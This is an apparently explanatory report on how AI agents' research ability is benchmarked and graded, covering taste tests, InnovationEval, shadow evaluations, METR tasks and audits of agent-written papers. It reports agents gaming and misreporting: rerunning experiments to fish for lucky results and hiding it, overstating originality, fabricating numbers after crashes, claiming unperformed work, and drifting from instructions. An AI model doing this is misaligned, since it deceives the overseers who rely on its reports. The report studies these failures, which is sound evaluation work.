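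Nobody carried out the projects, so the experts could also have agreed on wrong answers. When Wen and colleagues asked experts to pick the better of two ideas, they did no better than chance. Those ideas were about language processing, and the experts judging safety proposals may be better at it. Still, researchers can share a fashion or a blind spot, and a model that didn't share it would lose points on this benchmark for being right. One researcher's preferences, which others checked, supply the answers for 38 of the 92 pairs, so that person's taste has a large effect on the score.

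### Later reception as the answer key

A benchmark can also draw on the opinions of a whole field, which are a broader standard than those of a few researchers. *TastyBench*, an early-stage project that Parv Mahajan and two colleagues published in December 2025, uses citations to measure those opinions. It divides research taste into strategic taste, which is choosing what problem to work on, and tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. Tactical taste includes designing experiments that distinguish between hypotheses and interpreting ambiguous results. The test itself concerns strategic taste.

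Mahajan and colleagues collected 200 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models, each with at least 20 citations, and kept the 38 that proposed better algorithms for mathematics, coding or reasoning. For each paper they fitted a straight line to its citations over the first 15 months,

$$\text{citations}(t) = a + bt$$

and used the slope $b$, which they call citation velocity, to rank the papers. A language model then read short descriptions of the ideas, without the results, two at a time, and chose the project it would recommend. An Elo rating, the method that ranks chess players from their games, turned these choices into a second ranking.

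The two rankings had little in common. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at predicting which papers would gain citations quickly, even when told that citation velocity was the goal. Longer technical summaries didn't help much. With only 38 papers, a correlation has to exceed about 0.32 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so the test could easily have missed a modest ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correlation of 0.525 when it could read each paper's full introduction and methods, but those sections often discuss the results.

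*TastyBench* has no human baseline, so nobody knows whether an expert would have done better. The models it tested are also a year old. Every paper in the sample already had at least 20 citations, which excludes the failures that a researcher with good taste would most want to avoid. Mahajan and colleagues chose citation velocity partly because it favours improvements that other researchers can quickly use. For the same reason, it undervalues work whose value takes years to become clear, as happened with neural translation.

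The newer *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the literature as it stood in 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals in four research areas. It scored the proposals by their similarity to the work that the same research communities published in 2026. The models matched the communities' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. As with Jiang's comparison of ideas with later papers, a sound approach that nobody happened to publish gets no credit, so the test is better at measuring how closely models' thinking resembles the field's than how good it is.

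### Rediscovering a method that people found

Epoch AI's benchmark InnovationEval grades research by measured improvement rather than by opinion or citations. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the task, in which an agent must invent a training technique that improves on a strong existing baseline. The agent's technique is compared with one from a recent paper that the agent has never seen. In the first version, the paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique by which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agent's score is its technique's improvement over the baseline as a share of SDPO's improvement. If the baseline scored 50 and SDPO 60, a technique that scored 53 would earn 30 per cent.

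Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Unlike a Researcher in *TasteVal*, they had to write the code as well as think of the idea, run the experiments and analyse the results. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gains on a generous reading, apparently by copying earlier methods available to it. Its technique also slowed training considerably. When Epoch AI compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of the technique that followed the rules, the figure fell to 15 per cent.

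No program alone could have arrived at that 15 per cent. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it barely mentioned them in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its reruns at all. Both agents also made their methods sound more original than they were. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of such an agent's work carefully. InnovationEval therefore relies partly on expert graders, though it still uses a measured gain. Kirgis and colleagues propose a method called shadow evaluations, which relies entirely on expert graders.

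An agent can score low on InnovationEval even if its ideas are good. Newer models had probably been trained on the SDPO paper, but they still fell short of its results. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly reconstructing SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 couldn't match the published score even when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. So at least part of the difficulty is in carrying out an idea, including deciding when to abandon it.

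SDPO is also a demanding yardstick because it worked well enough to publish. If ten research groups each spent 3,000 GPU-hours looking for a better training technique, perhaps only one or two would find anything as good, and the others would look as unimpressive as Sol. Epoch AI has so far used only one paper, which may suit agents unusually well or badly, but it plans to repeat the test with other papers.

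### Why a model can match experts on one test and fail another

Claude Opus 5 has a compute multiplier of 1.29 on *TasteVal*, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.33, so it is roughly level with the experts. On *TASTE*, it does no better than guessing. Since the same model produced both results, differences between model generations don't explain the conflict. More likely, the results differ because each test comes with a different part of the problem already solved.

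| Test | What the designers supply | What the model decides | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TasteVal* | Problem, metric and a Coder | Which experiments to run and what to make of them | Good results for little computing |
| *TASTE* | Two written proposals | Which is better | Agreeing with a confident researcher |
| *TastyBench* | Descriptions of published ideas | Which project to recommend | Matching the order in which papers gained citations |
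| InnovationEval | Goal, metric and baseline | The technique, the code, the experiments and the analysis | Matching the gains of a published method |

Feedback is probably the biggest difference. In *TasteVal*, Opus 5 can propose a poor experiment, lose an hour or two of its 40, and do better next time. When it compares two proposals, it must rely on foresight alone. Jaffe and Sherburn tested foresight separately by asking models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier attempts. They measured each error against the typical change from one experiment to the next. Repeating the previous score gives an average error of 0.608, and random variation in training keeps the error above about 0.211. Models have closed half of the gap between those two figures and, at the present rate, will not close 90 per cent of it until October 2030. That is much slower than a doubling every three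 months. The two measures have different scales, but the contrast suggests that a good part of models' recent gains comes from using results well, and less from predicting what will work.

The tests also use experts differently. *TasteVal* compares models with individual experts and judges both by the results, so a model can outscore the experts. In *TASTE*, the experts write the answer key, so a model with better judgment than theirs would get little credit for it, and an outside observer couldn't distinguish its better answers from mistakes.

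Two tests give conflicting results on whether models are better at planning the details of research than at choosing its direction. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than the published work of a leading political scientist, but mostly failed to pick better questions. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong and colleagues found that models came closest to researchers on broad directions and fell short on the details. Hall and Myers asked whether a model's choices were better than a scholar's, while Zhong and colleagues asked whether they were similar to a community's, and broad directions may be easier to guess. Which they do better will remain uncertain until somebody scores both kinds of choice by what they lead to.

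For small projects, such a test needn't be expensive. The team with five ideas for cheaper training could have a model choose one, then run all five and calculate how much more the best idea saved than the chosen one. If each idea took 40 hours on one H100, at the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume, the computing would cost $500. At InnovationEval's scale of 3,000 hours per idea, it would cost $37,500, which is well within a large company's means. The calculation works because all five ideas aim to reduce the cost of training. If the team were choosing between cheaper training and a better way to detect deception, it would have no common unit for comparing the two projects, even after finishing both.

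## Open-ended research graded by experts

When a conference has to choose between a paper on cheaper training and one on detecting deception, people who know the field read both and judge which is better, without converting them into a common unit. A few evaluators have begun to test AI agents the same way, by having experts judge their work. This lets them set tasks where the agent must decide what data to use, what would count as an answer, and when to give up on an idea.

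### An unpublished question and the people who answered it

In the shadow evaluations that Kirgis and colleagues published in August 2026, an agent receives the central question of a research paper that isn't public yet and works on it without seeing the paper. The paper's authors then grade the result as if they were reviewing it for a conference. They have spent months on the same question, and the agent can't have learned their findings from the web or its training data.

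Two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, each contributed a question. One team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, was studying the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other, which included Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, wanted a way to detect when a model that predicts from tables of data is given data unlike its examples. Kirgis and colleagues call the two projects Personas and TabPFN.

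Both runs used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a harness that can run models from different companies. The agent had a virtual machine, full web access, $3,000 of credit for model usage and separate credit for graphics processors. It could delegate jobs to subagents and check its spending and remaining time at any point. The deadline was 120 hours, but when both agents submitted drafts that their own reviews had rated as weak rejects, Kirgis and colleagues gave them another 24 hours. They intervened two other times, once to fix a bug in OpenClaw and once to ask for a more readable rewrite.

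The original authors rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, found its experiments "bizarre" and thought the results came from choices the agent had made after the fact. Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, called its central inference a "proof by example" because the agent had tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work.

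The engineering went much better. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, produced complete papers, and overcame every technical obstacle except the OpenClaw bug. When four rented machines kept crashing, for example, the TabPFN agent worked out that a system directory was missing. Kirgis and colleagues had polled twelve collaborators who study AI beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered a question about technical errors expected the agents to hit some they couldn't resolve.

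The literature reviews also impressed both reviewers, who said the agents' opening hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. A minor finding in the Personas paper was potentially interesting. Earlier research had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. The agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect.

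### Forty-two hours planned, five used

Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures in the logs. The agents misjudged how good the evidence in a publishable paper has to be. They responded to criticism with small repairs when they needed new ideas, and they seldom started over when an approach was failing. They also managed time and money badly and gradually stopped following their instructions.

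The Personas agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring three methods before committing to one. It tried the first, saw some basic positive results and disregarded the other two, ending its exploration after five hours. Kirgis and colleagues had seen pilot agents commit too early, so they barred the agent from writing its paper for the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged that it had explored enough. A fixed program probably could not have identified the agent's choice as premature, since the first method did seem to work and nobody had run the other two.

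The agent hoped to show that traits it trained into a model would carry over to behaviour it hadn't trained. When an early test found no such effect, it switched to a negative claim and used a lot of computing to confirm it by repeating the experiment on models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The first AI reviewer gave the draft 3 out of 10. The agent ran the stronger experiments the reviewer demanded. It later compared its method with a rival on an equal training budget, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. In the extra 24 hours it committed to a new method, which failed after nine hours on three processors. It finished with nearly two thirds of its credit unspent. A human team with that much money left would probably have gone back to the two methods the agent had skipped.

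The TabPFN agent tried more approaches, ruling out six in the first 14 hours. It spent the remaining hundred-odd hours on a paper arguing that the detector it was meant to build could not exist. Most of its tests were small and used artificial changes in the data. As with the trial of the new optimizer, tests this small can easily miss a method that works, so six failures in a row were weaker evidence than they seemed. The task was partly to blame, because it required a paper and gave the agent no way to report failure.

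Neither agent seemed able to judge how much it could do in a day. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models learn from human writing how long work takes, whereas an agent can redraft a paper hundreds of times in a few hours. They point to a similar problem on PostTrainBench, where testers had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before time ran out. Both agents also forgot limits they had acknowledged early on. Their papers ran onto a tenth page, and NeurIPS, which allows nine, would have rejected them without review.

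### How much two rejections can show

The collaborators' median estimate of the chance of at least a weak accept was 30 per cent. An agent that could write an acceptable paper on 30 per cent of such questions would still fail on two in a row 49 per cent of the time, so the two failures hardly contradict the estimate. By the usual 95 per cent standard, they rule out only success rates above about 78 per cent. The grades and logs are better evidence than the number of failures, because neither paper came close to acceptance and the agents made the same kinds of mistake on two unrelated questions.

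The choice of graders is a more serious weakness. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were coauthors of the evaluation. Stephan Rabanser, who co-wrote the original TabPFN paper, also belonged to the five-person core team that ran the evaluation. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they are known for their view that AI is unlikely to improve itself explosively soon. They recruited collaborators who disagree with them, and would like future core teams to include opponents.

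Only a strong bias could turn a good paper into a 1 out of 6, though, and outsiders can check many of the objections, such as hand-picked data. At first they could do so only for the Personas run, because the TabPFN team's own paper was still unpublished and Kirgis and colleagues withheld the agent's version. Bias will matter more as agents improve, because grading one point too harshly makes no difference to these two papers but could change the verdict on a borderline one. Kirgis and colleagues mention a similar project in the natural sciences in which the graders are experts who did not write the original paper. That removes the personal stake, but the project uses published papers, so an agent may already have seen the answer.

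Some of the failures may be due to the harness, the software around the model, rather than the model itself. A reader of Kapoor and Narayanan's essay pointed out that budgeting time, calling in reviewers and deciding when to stop exploring all depend on the harness. The OpenClaw bug made things worse by forcing 14 resets in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, and each reset erased some of the agent's memory. After the pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the harness. Much as the agents had done in their research, it read too much into a single run and rewrote rules throughout the harness without fixing the main problems.

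To check whether the harness was responsible, they repeated the TabPFN project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent also ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It made the opposite budgeting mistake, in that it spent the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and began to scale up a promising approach only when most of the money was gone. It did find a real dataset in which the data had shifted, which the first agent had mostly done without. The repeat makes it less likely that OpenClaw or one company's model caused the failures, but because it reused the same question, it adds little evidence about how agents would do on other questions.

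Companies have since released better models, and Kirgis and colleagues planned follow-ups with Opus 5 and Fable 5, although Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI R&D. The results seem to depend on how capable the model is. In pilot runs with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature and wrote papers too poor to send to the original authors. In *TasteVal*, the newest models are also now better than experts at choosing experiments when the goal is clear. The two rejections are therefore evidence about agents in mid-2026, and today's agents would probably do better, though it is unclear by how much.

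A similar agent running on the older Opus 4.6 had built and released an iPhone app by itself, so project length is not the whole difficulty. The app project gave the agent a clear idea of what it was making. How much the difficulty matters for AI R&D depends on how much of that work resembles the two NeurIPS questions, and Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much does. Kapoor and Narayanan expect rapid progress on narrow goals such as efficiency, where companies already use agents productively, but doubt that such progress alone would lead to an explosion.

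### METR's tests of judgment

METR has tested newer models on smaller pieces of judgment-heavy work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November, describes longer and more open-ended tasks that METR added to its suite. In one, a model designs a new evaluation of AI systems and METR's researchers score the design. In another, the model rates philosophical arguments.

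On the design task, METR employees did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Yet the same article reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) also reports both results, and adds that no design was good enough for METR to use in its research.

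Both can be true if the bar is lower than the standard for an evaluation METR would run. Neither article defines the bar, and their agreement isn't independent confirmation, because both draw on reporting by MIT Technology Review. The safest reading is that the best model has reached roughly the minimum standard, but METR has not yet received a design it wants to use.

It would help to know how often METR's staff find a human colleague's design useful, a figure that neither article gives. If they would use only one human design in ten, then ten designs from an equally good model would all fall short about 35 per cent of the time:

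$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

Research organisations discard many of their own proposals, so finding that none of ten model proposals was useful doesn't by itself show how far the models trail people. Ten failures would be strong evidence against the models if the organisations would use half of the proposals from their own researchers.

For the philosophical arguments there was a human comparison, and the models did worse. When METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 ahead of its release in September, one of its five tasks came from a dataset of rated conceptual arguments, and another was a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun. The November task probably uses the same dataset of arguments, in which case people had to judge each argument only once. Anyone can then compare a new model's ratings with the stored ones with almost no extra work, as in *TASTE*. Judgments of evaluation designs can't be reused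 this way, because every model writes different designs and somebody at METR has to read them.

Progress is also harder to track on such tasks. Faisal reports that the length of tasks leading models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months and has reached roughly a working week. He concludes that AI is improving far more slowly where nobody can say for sure what good work looks like. Two verbal grades a year apart can't show this, though it may be true. Moving from clearly below a bar to slightly above it could be a small improvement or a very large one, depending on where the models started. METR's time horizons now have a related weakness, because most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, and METR has only a few such tasks so far.

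### Why evaluators rarely ask experts

Suppose somebody wanted to turn the shadow evaluations into a proper benchmark. To estimate a success rate of around 50 per cent to within 10 percentage points either way, with 95 per cent confidence, the number of questions would have to be about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.1^2} \approx 96$$

Model credit for 96 questions at $3,000 each would cost $288,000, which a large AI company could easily afford. Finding the people would be harder. Ninety-six teams would each have to hand over an unpublished question and then review the result. If each review took two days, grading one model would take 192 working days, and grading the next would take another 192. Finding out why an agent failed takes even longer. Kapoor and Narayanan report that their team spent over a hundred hours on the logs.

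Questions also become less reliable as tests once their answers are published. The original Personas paper is now public, so a later model may have trained on it, and an agent with web access could look it up. Evaluators can find new unpublished papers, as Kirgis and colleagues propose, but then this year's model and next year's will be tested on different questions, which makes their scores harder to compare.

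Even with enough time and money, experts may disagree about what they read. NeurIPS measured this in 2014 and 2021 by sending some submissions to two separate committees. According to Kirgis and colleagues, about half of the variation in review scores was subjective, and the committees reached opposite decisions on about a quarter of the papers. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the review.

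A quarter and a half sound like different findings, but they are nearly the same one. Suppose each committee accepts 25 per cent of papers, which is close to the conference's usual rate. If they disagree on 25 per cent of papers, then 12.5 per cent are ones that the first committee accepts and the second rejects. As a share of everything the first committee accepts, that is

$$\frac{12.5\%}{25\%} = 50\%$$

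Two committees that picked papers at random would do worse, but not vastly worse. They would disagree on 37.5 per cent of papers, and each would reject 75 per cent of the papers the other accepted. Real reviewers therefore agree more often than chance would predict, though their decisions are much closer to random than most authors would like to think. Some of the agreement presumably comes from papers that are plainly bad, as the two agents' papers were.

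More reviewers would help. If half of the variation in a single reviewer's scores is personal opinion, and reviewers' opinions are independent, then the share of the variation in an average of $k$ reviews that reflects a common view is

$$\frac{k}{k+1}$$

That gives a reliability of 50 per cent for one reviewer, 75 per cent for three and 90 per cent for nine. The authors who graded the shadow evaluations knew their subjects far better than a typical conference reviewer, so their scores may well be more reliable than this, but nobody has measured by how much. Recruiting nine people who have spent months on the same unpublished question would be close to impossible.

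Developers of AI research systems have tried ordinary blind review instead, which at least hides who wrote the paper. In 2025 the AI Scientist-v2, a system that generates whole papers, produced three papers for a conference workshop. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers then withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Kirgis and colleagues warn that such successes are easy to manufacture, because generating papers costs little and developers need not report the failures. A developer who reports only the successes is like a team that tests 20 useless variants and keeps whichever one passes. Conference reviewers also have little time for each paper, and NeurIPS asks its reviewers to examine the core arguments without checking every line.

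### Language models as reviewers

An LLM judge could remove most of the cost of expert grading. It can grade a paper against a rubric in minutes and do the same for every new model. Companies already use such judges for open-ended work. Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic cites Claude's rising success rate in open-ended coding sessions, as graded by a language model, as part of its evidence that AI is playing a growing role in AI development.

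Whether this is good enough depends on how well the judge agrees with experts, and simple agreement can be a misleading measure. The two NeurIPS committees agreed on about 75 per cent of papers. If a committee accepts a quarter of its submissions, a program that rejects every paper without reading it will also agree with the committee 75 per cent of the time. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa,

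$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_c}{1 - p_c}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_c$ is the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each grader accepts. For the two committees, $p_c$ is 62.5 per cent and kappa is about 0.33. For the program that rejects everything, $p_c$ is 75 per cent and kappa is zero. An LLM judge that reached 0.33 would be about as consistent with a committee as another committee is, and it would be unreasonable to ask for much more.

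Measurements of LLM judges often leave this question open. In the data-science benchmark described earlier, a judge's total marks came within 10 per cent of people's. That is reassuring if the projects varied a lot in quality, but if people gave nearly all of them between 60 and 70 marks out of 100, a judge that gave every project 65 would pass the same test. In Jiang's study of research ideas, later publications revealed a difference between two sets of ideas, but the LLM judge missed it.

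The shadow evaluations allow a closer comparison, because people and language models reviewed the same papers. Each agent could consult a subagent that saw only the finished document and a NeurIPS review form. It could also use three outside AI tools, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the CMU Paper Reviewer and refine.ink. Kirgis and colleagues set the human reviewers' main criticisms beside those in the agents' final self-reviews, and many of them match:

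| Paper | Human reviewer | Agent's final self-review |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | The five main traits look hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and make the easiest possible case |
| Personas | One measure is weak and may be circular | A fixed word list might measure topic when it should measure wordiness |
| Personas | The writing is dense and hedged | A 40-line hedged passage argues with imaginary reviewers |
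| TabPFN | A few failures can't show that no signal works | Six hand-designed statistics can't establish that there is no advantage |
| TabPFN | The paper adds little to earlier work | The result largely confirms what people already believed |

The self-reviews never recommended acceptance, and the TabPFN agent went through ten rounds of revision that each ended in a weak reject. The AI reviewers found the flaws that the experts considered fatal but listed them among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. An agent that fixes 19 of 20 comments is no nearer to acceptance if the remaining comment is that the data can't support the conclusion. Rubric designers can partly address this by marking certain criteria as essential, as Cognition does for code, but in open-ended research it is hard to know beforehand which flaw will be fatal.

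The self-reviews were also too lenient. They mostly gave weak rejects to papers that the experts rejected outright, and a weak reject suggests that another revision might be enough. Kirgis and colleagues think harsher verdicts might have led the agents to change their approach. The outside tools also disagreed with one another. The Stanford tool recommended acceptance for early drafts, while the others were far more critical. Having several reviewers doesn't help if the agent can choose which one to believe, and both agents cited the Stanford tool's lenient verdict in their final reports.

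Because the AI reviewers spotted serious problems that the agents couldn't fix, Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at judging research than at doing it. If so, companies could train research agents on AI reviewers' scores, much as Yin and colleagues trained a chat model on a reward model's scores. But rejecting two bad papers doesn't show that a reviewer can recognise good ones. A judge that is right about four papers in five would reject both 64 per cent of the time, and a judge that rejects everything would always reject both. The detailed match between the criticisms is some evidence that the reviews were perceptive, although complaints about small samples or dense writing would fit many papers.

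A better test would mix the agents' papers with strong human papers on the same questions, hide who wrote each one, and check whether the AI reviewers rank them as experts do. An AI reviewer that passed would still need another test before a company trained a model on its scores, because training would push the model toward whatever the reviewer scores highly. The shadow agents were not being trained, but they did revise their papers repeatedly in response to AI reviews. They handled criticism mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, which made their papers harder to fault and, as Africa remarked of the Personas agent's hypotheses, less interesting.

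## Tests of whether agents can tell a real result from a false one

The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations raised many of the same objections as the experts, but two bad papers can't show how often AI reviewers are right. Measuring that requires research whose soundness is already known. An evaluator can add a flaw to a sound experiment and see whether a model notices, ask the model about a finding that other researchers have since tried to replicate, or check a paper against the code and logs behind it.

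### Planting an error

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can spot a badly designed experiment, using 1,858 pairs of experiment designs. One design in each pair describes an experiment from a paper chosen for a talk or a spotlight at a leading machine-learning conference. The other is the same text with one harmful change, which typically affects about 2 per cent of it. The change might give the new method more tuning than its rival, or let test data leak into training. The model must say which design is sounder, and it gets credit only if it picks the original both when it comes first and when it comes second, so random guessing would score 25 per cent.

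Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9 per cent. Some models' answers depended heavily on the order in which the two designs were presented. The older Opus 4.6 was right in about 66 per cent of single comparisons but chose correctly in both orders for only 43 per cent of pairs. Models that chose the flawed design had often identified the flaw but accepted it because the practice was common in the field or because the flawed design came with a more detailed explanation.

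Ebadian and colleagues left out pairs that some models found easy, which makes the test harder than a random sample would be. They also estimate that only 86 per cent of the pairs contain a real and consequential flaw. A judge that got all of those right and half of the others would score 93 per cent, so Opus 5 is closer to the ceiling than it looks. People with graduate training in machine learning checked a sample of the pairs. When they rejected one, they mostly agreed that the change altered the experiment but not that it made the results worse, and such debatable pairs make poor test questions.

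These checkers' results can't serve as a human baseline, because the checkers knew that one design in each pair was flawed, saw the differences highlighted, and judged many pairs that strong models had failed. So nobody knows whether an expert would do better or worse than 77.9 per cent. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a more direct human test, in which eight machine-learning researchers look for planted errors in an agent-written paper, four of them with help from an AI auditor. With groups this small, though, if all four people in one group found an error and only one in the other did, the difference would still not be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

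A researcher reading a proposal doesn't normally have a sound version to compare it with. When Ebadian and colleagues had models score each design on its own, on a scale of 0 to 100, Opus 5 gave the original the higher score in only 68.8 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Finding errors in whole papers is closer to ordinary reviewing. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 machine-learning and 15 astrophysics papers, ranging from a flipped sign in a minor term to percentages that add up to more than 100. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 81 per cent of the errors in the machine-learning papers and 61 per cent in the astrophysics papers. Two small models that other developers had trained for reviewing found under 3 per cent, even in machine learning, their own field. Zubeldia and colleagues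 planted only objective errors with a definite location, and did not test whether the models could judge if a result is new or important.

Missing information is harder to notice than wrong information. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some of them by deleting text. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions. One removed a statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. Without that statement, a reader should wonder what they left out. GPT-5.6 Sol similarly didn't mention its reruns on InnovationEval.

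### False alarms and the number of false results

The system that caught 71 of Litvak's errors made 512 comments, and nobody checked whether the other comments were right. It cost 30 cents a paper to run. If each comment took a person ten minutes to check, the ten papers would take about 85 hours, so nearly all of the cost would be for human labor.

An evaluator can estimate false alarms by also running the reviewer on undamaged papers. Zubeldia and colleagues did this and found false-positive rates below 10 per cent for most systems. But undamaged papers contain mistakes too, and *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) points out that an automatic scorer will count the detection of a genuine, unplanted error as a false alarm. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) reports a similar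 case in scientific code. Its checks stopped 64 of 65 planted defects. The models that caught the most defects also rejected the most undamaged code, but most of their objections were about real weaknesses.

How much a reviewer's approval is worth also depends on how many of the results it reads are false. Suppose it catches 80 per cent of false results and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of real ones. If 20 results in 100 are false, it passes 72 real ones and 4 false ones, so about 5 per cent of what it passes is wrong. If 80 in 100 are false, it passes 18 real ones and 16 false ones, and the share that is wrong becomes

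$$\frac{16}{18+16} \approx 47\%$$

A team that tests many ideas that are unlikely to work is closer to the second case. A team can't use a planted-error benchmark to find out which case it is closer to, because the benchmark's designers decide how many errors to plant. Litvak and Ebadian and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how common such errors are in real papers.

### Findings whose truth came out later

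Replication studies, which repeat an earlier experiment to see whether its result holds, are a source of naturally occurring errors. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) trained simple trading programs on the outcomes of hundreds of replications. The programs then bet alongside people on whether further findings would replicate. With a few exceptions, these mixed markets did at least as well as markets of programs alone, which suggests that the people's judgment helped.

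Forecasts made before a study's findings are known work in a similar way. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) found that models gave fairly well-calibrated ranges for the effects that economics studies would report, with wider ranges for effects that were harder to predict. This skill helps in judging results because a researcher has to know which surprising findings to check again.

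This kind of test can only use questions that somebody has funded research to answer. These two take their questions from social and other empirical sciences, not AI R&D. An AI company could build its own version from its archives by showing a model old results from small experiments and asking which ones held up in larger models. But the archive would have answers only for the ideas the company scaled up, presumably the ones that had looked best.

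### Reading the code and logs behind a paper

An evaluator who has the files behind a paper can check whether the experiments happened as described. In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave their LLM judge access to agents' code and logs. In eight of ten tasks that Claude Code attempted using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data. Typically a program had crashed and the agent had generated plausible numbers instead, even when its instructions forbade this. Human reviewers, who mostly read only the papers, caught some cases because the numbers looked wrong. In one, random sampling should have scored about 0.5, but the paper reported 0.65.

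In May 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, compared reviews with and without the files. Their system, ResearchArena, had three newer agents write 117 computer-science papers at about $9 each. One AI reviewer scored the papers alone, on a scale from 0 to 10, and others scored them with the code and logs. The researchers also inspected every paper and its files themselves:

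| Agent | Score from the paper alone | Score with code and logs | Papers that didn't match their files | Papers with too few or too narrow experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 26% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 41% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 82% |

Judged on the papers alone, Claude Code scored clearly higher than Codex and about the same as a typical human submission to ICLR, a leading conference. When the files were included, its lead almost disappeared. Codex reported its work most faithfully, but many of its experiments were too small to show much, so a reviewer who checked only for honesty would overrate it.

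The drop in scores reflects a change of reviewers as well as access to the files. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, whose lenient verdicts the shadow agents had cited, scored the papers without the files. The three agents did the reviews with the files, including reviews of their own papers. The Stanford tool is also a weak judge of human-written papers. On 200 ICLR papers, it scored accepted papers only 0.25 points above rejected ones, while human reviewers put them 1.52 points apart. The mismatches the researchers found by hand are better evidence that a paper read without its files can mislead.

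Human reviewers don't often look at the files either. One of the 45 scientists who judged AI reviews for *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) remarked that a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code, where an AI reviewer had found a fault. Often reviewers can't check the files because they haven't been released. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83 per cent released their code but only 38 per cent released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

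Agents have improved since then, though unevenly. In October 2026, *Into the Unknown* reported on nine agents that each wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, in directions the papers' authors had proposed. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted the logs. The check is strict, since one fault is enough to fail a submission. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 submissions, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed.

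GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so it graded its own papers. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) regraded 30 of the submissions with a model from another company. The new judge ranked the companies' agents in the same order but passed twice as many papers. Astra's lead may therefore be real, but the number of papers that count as honest depends a good deal on the judge.

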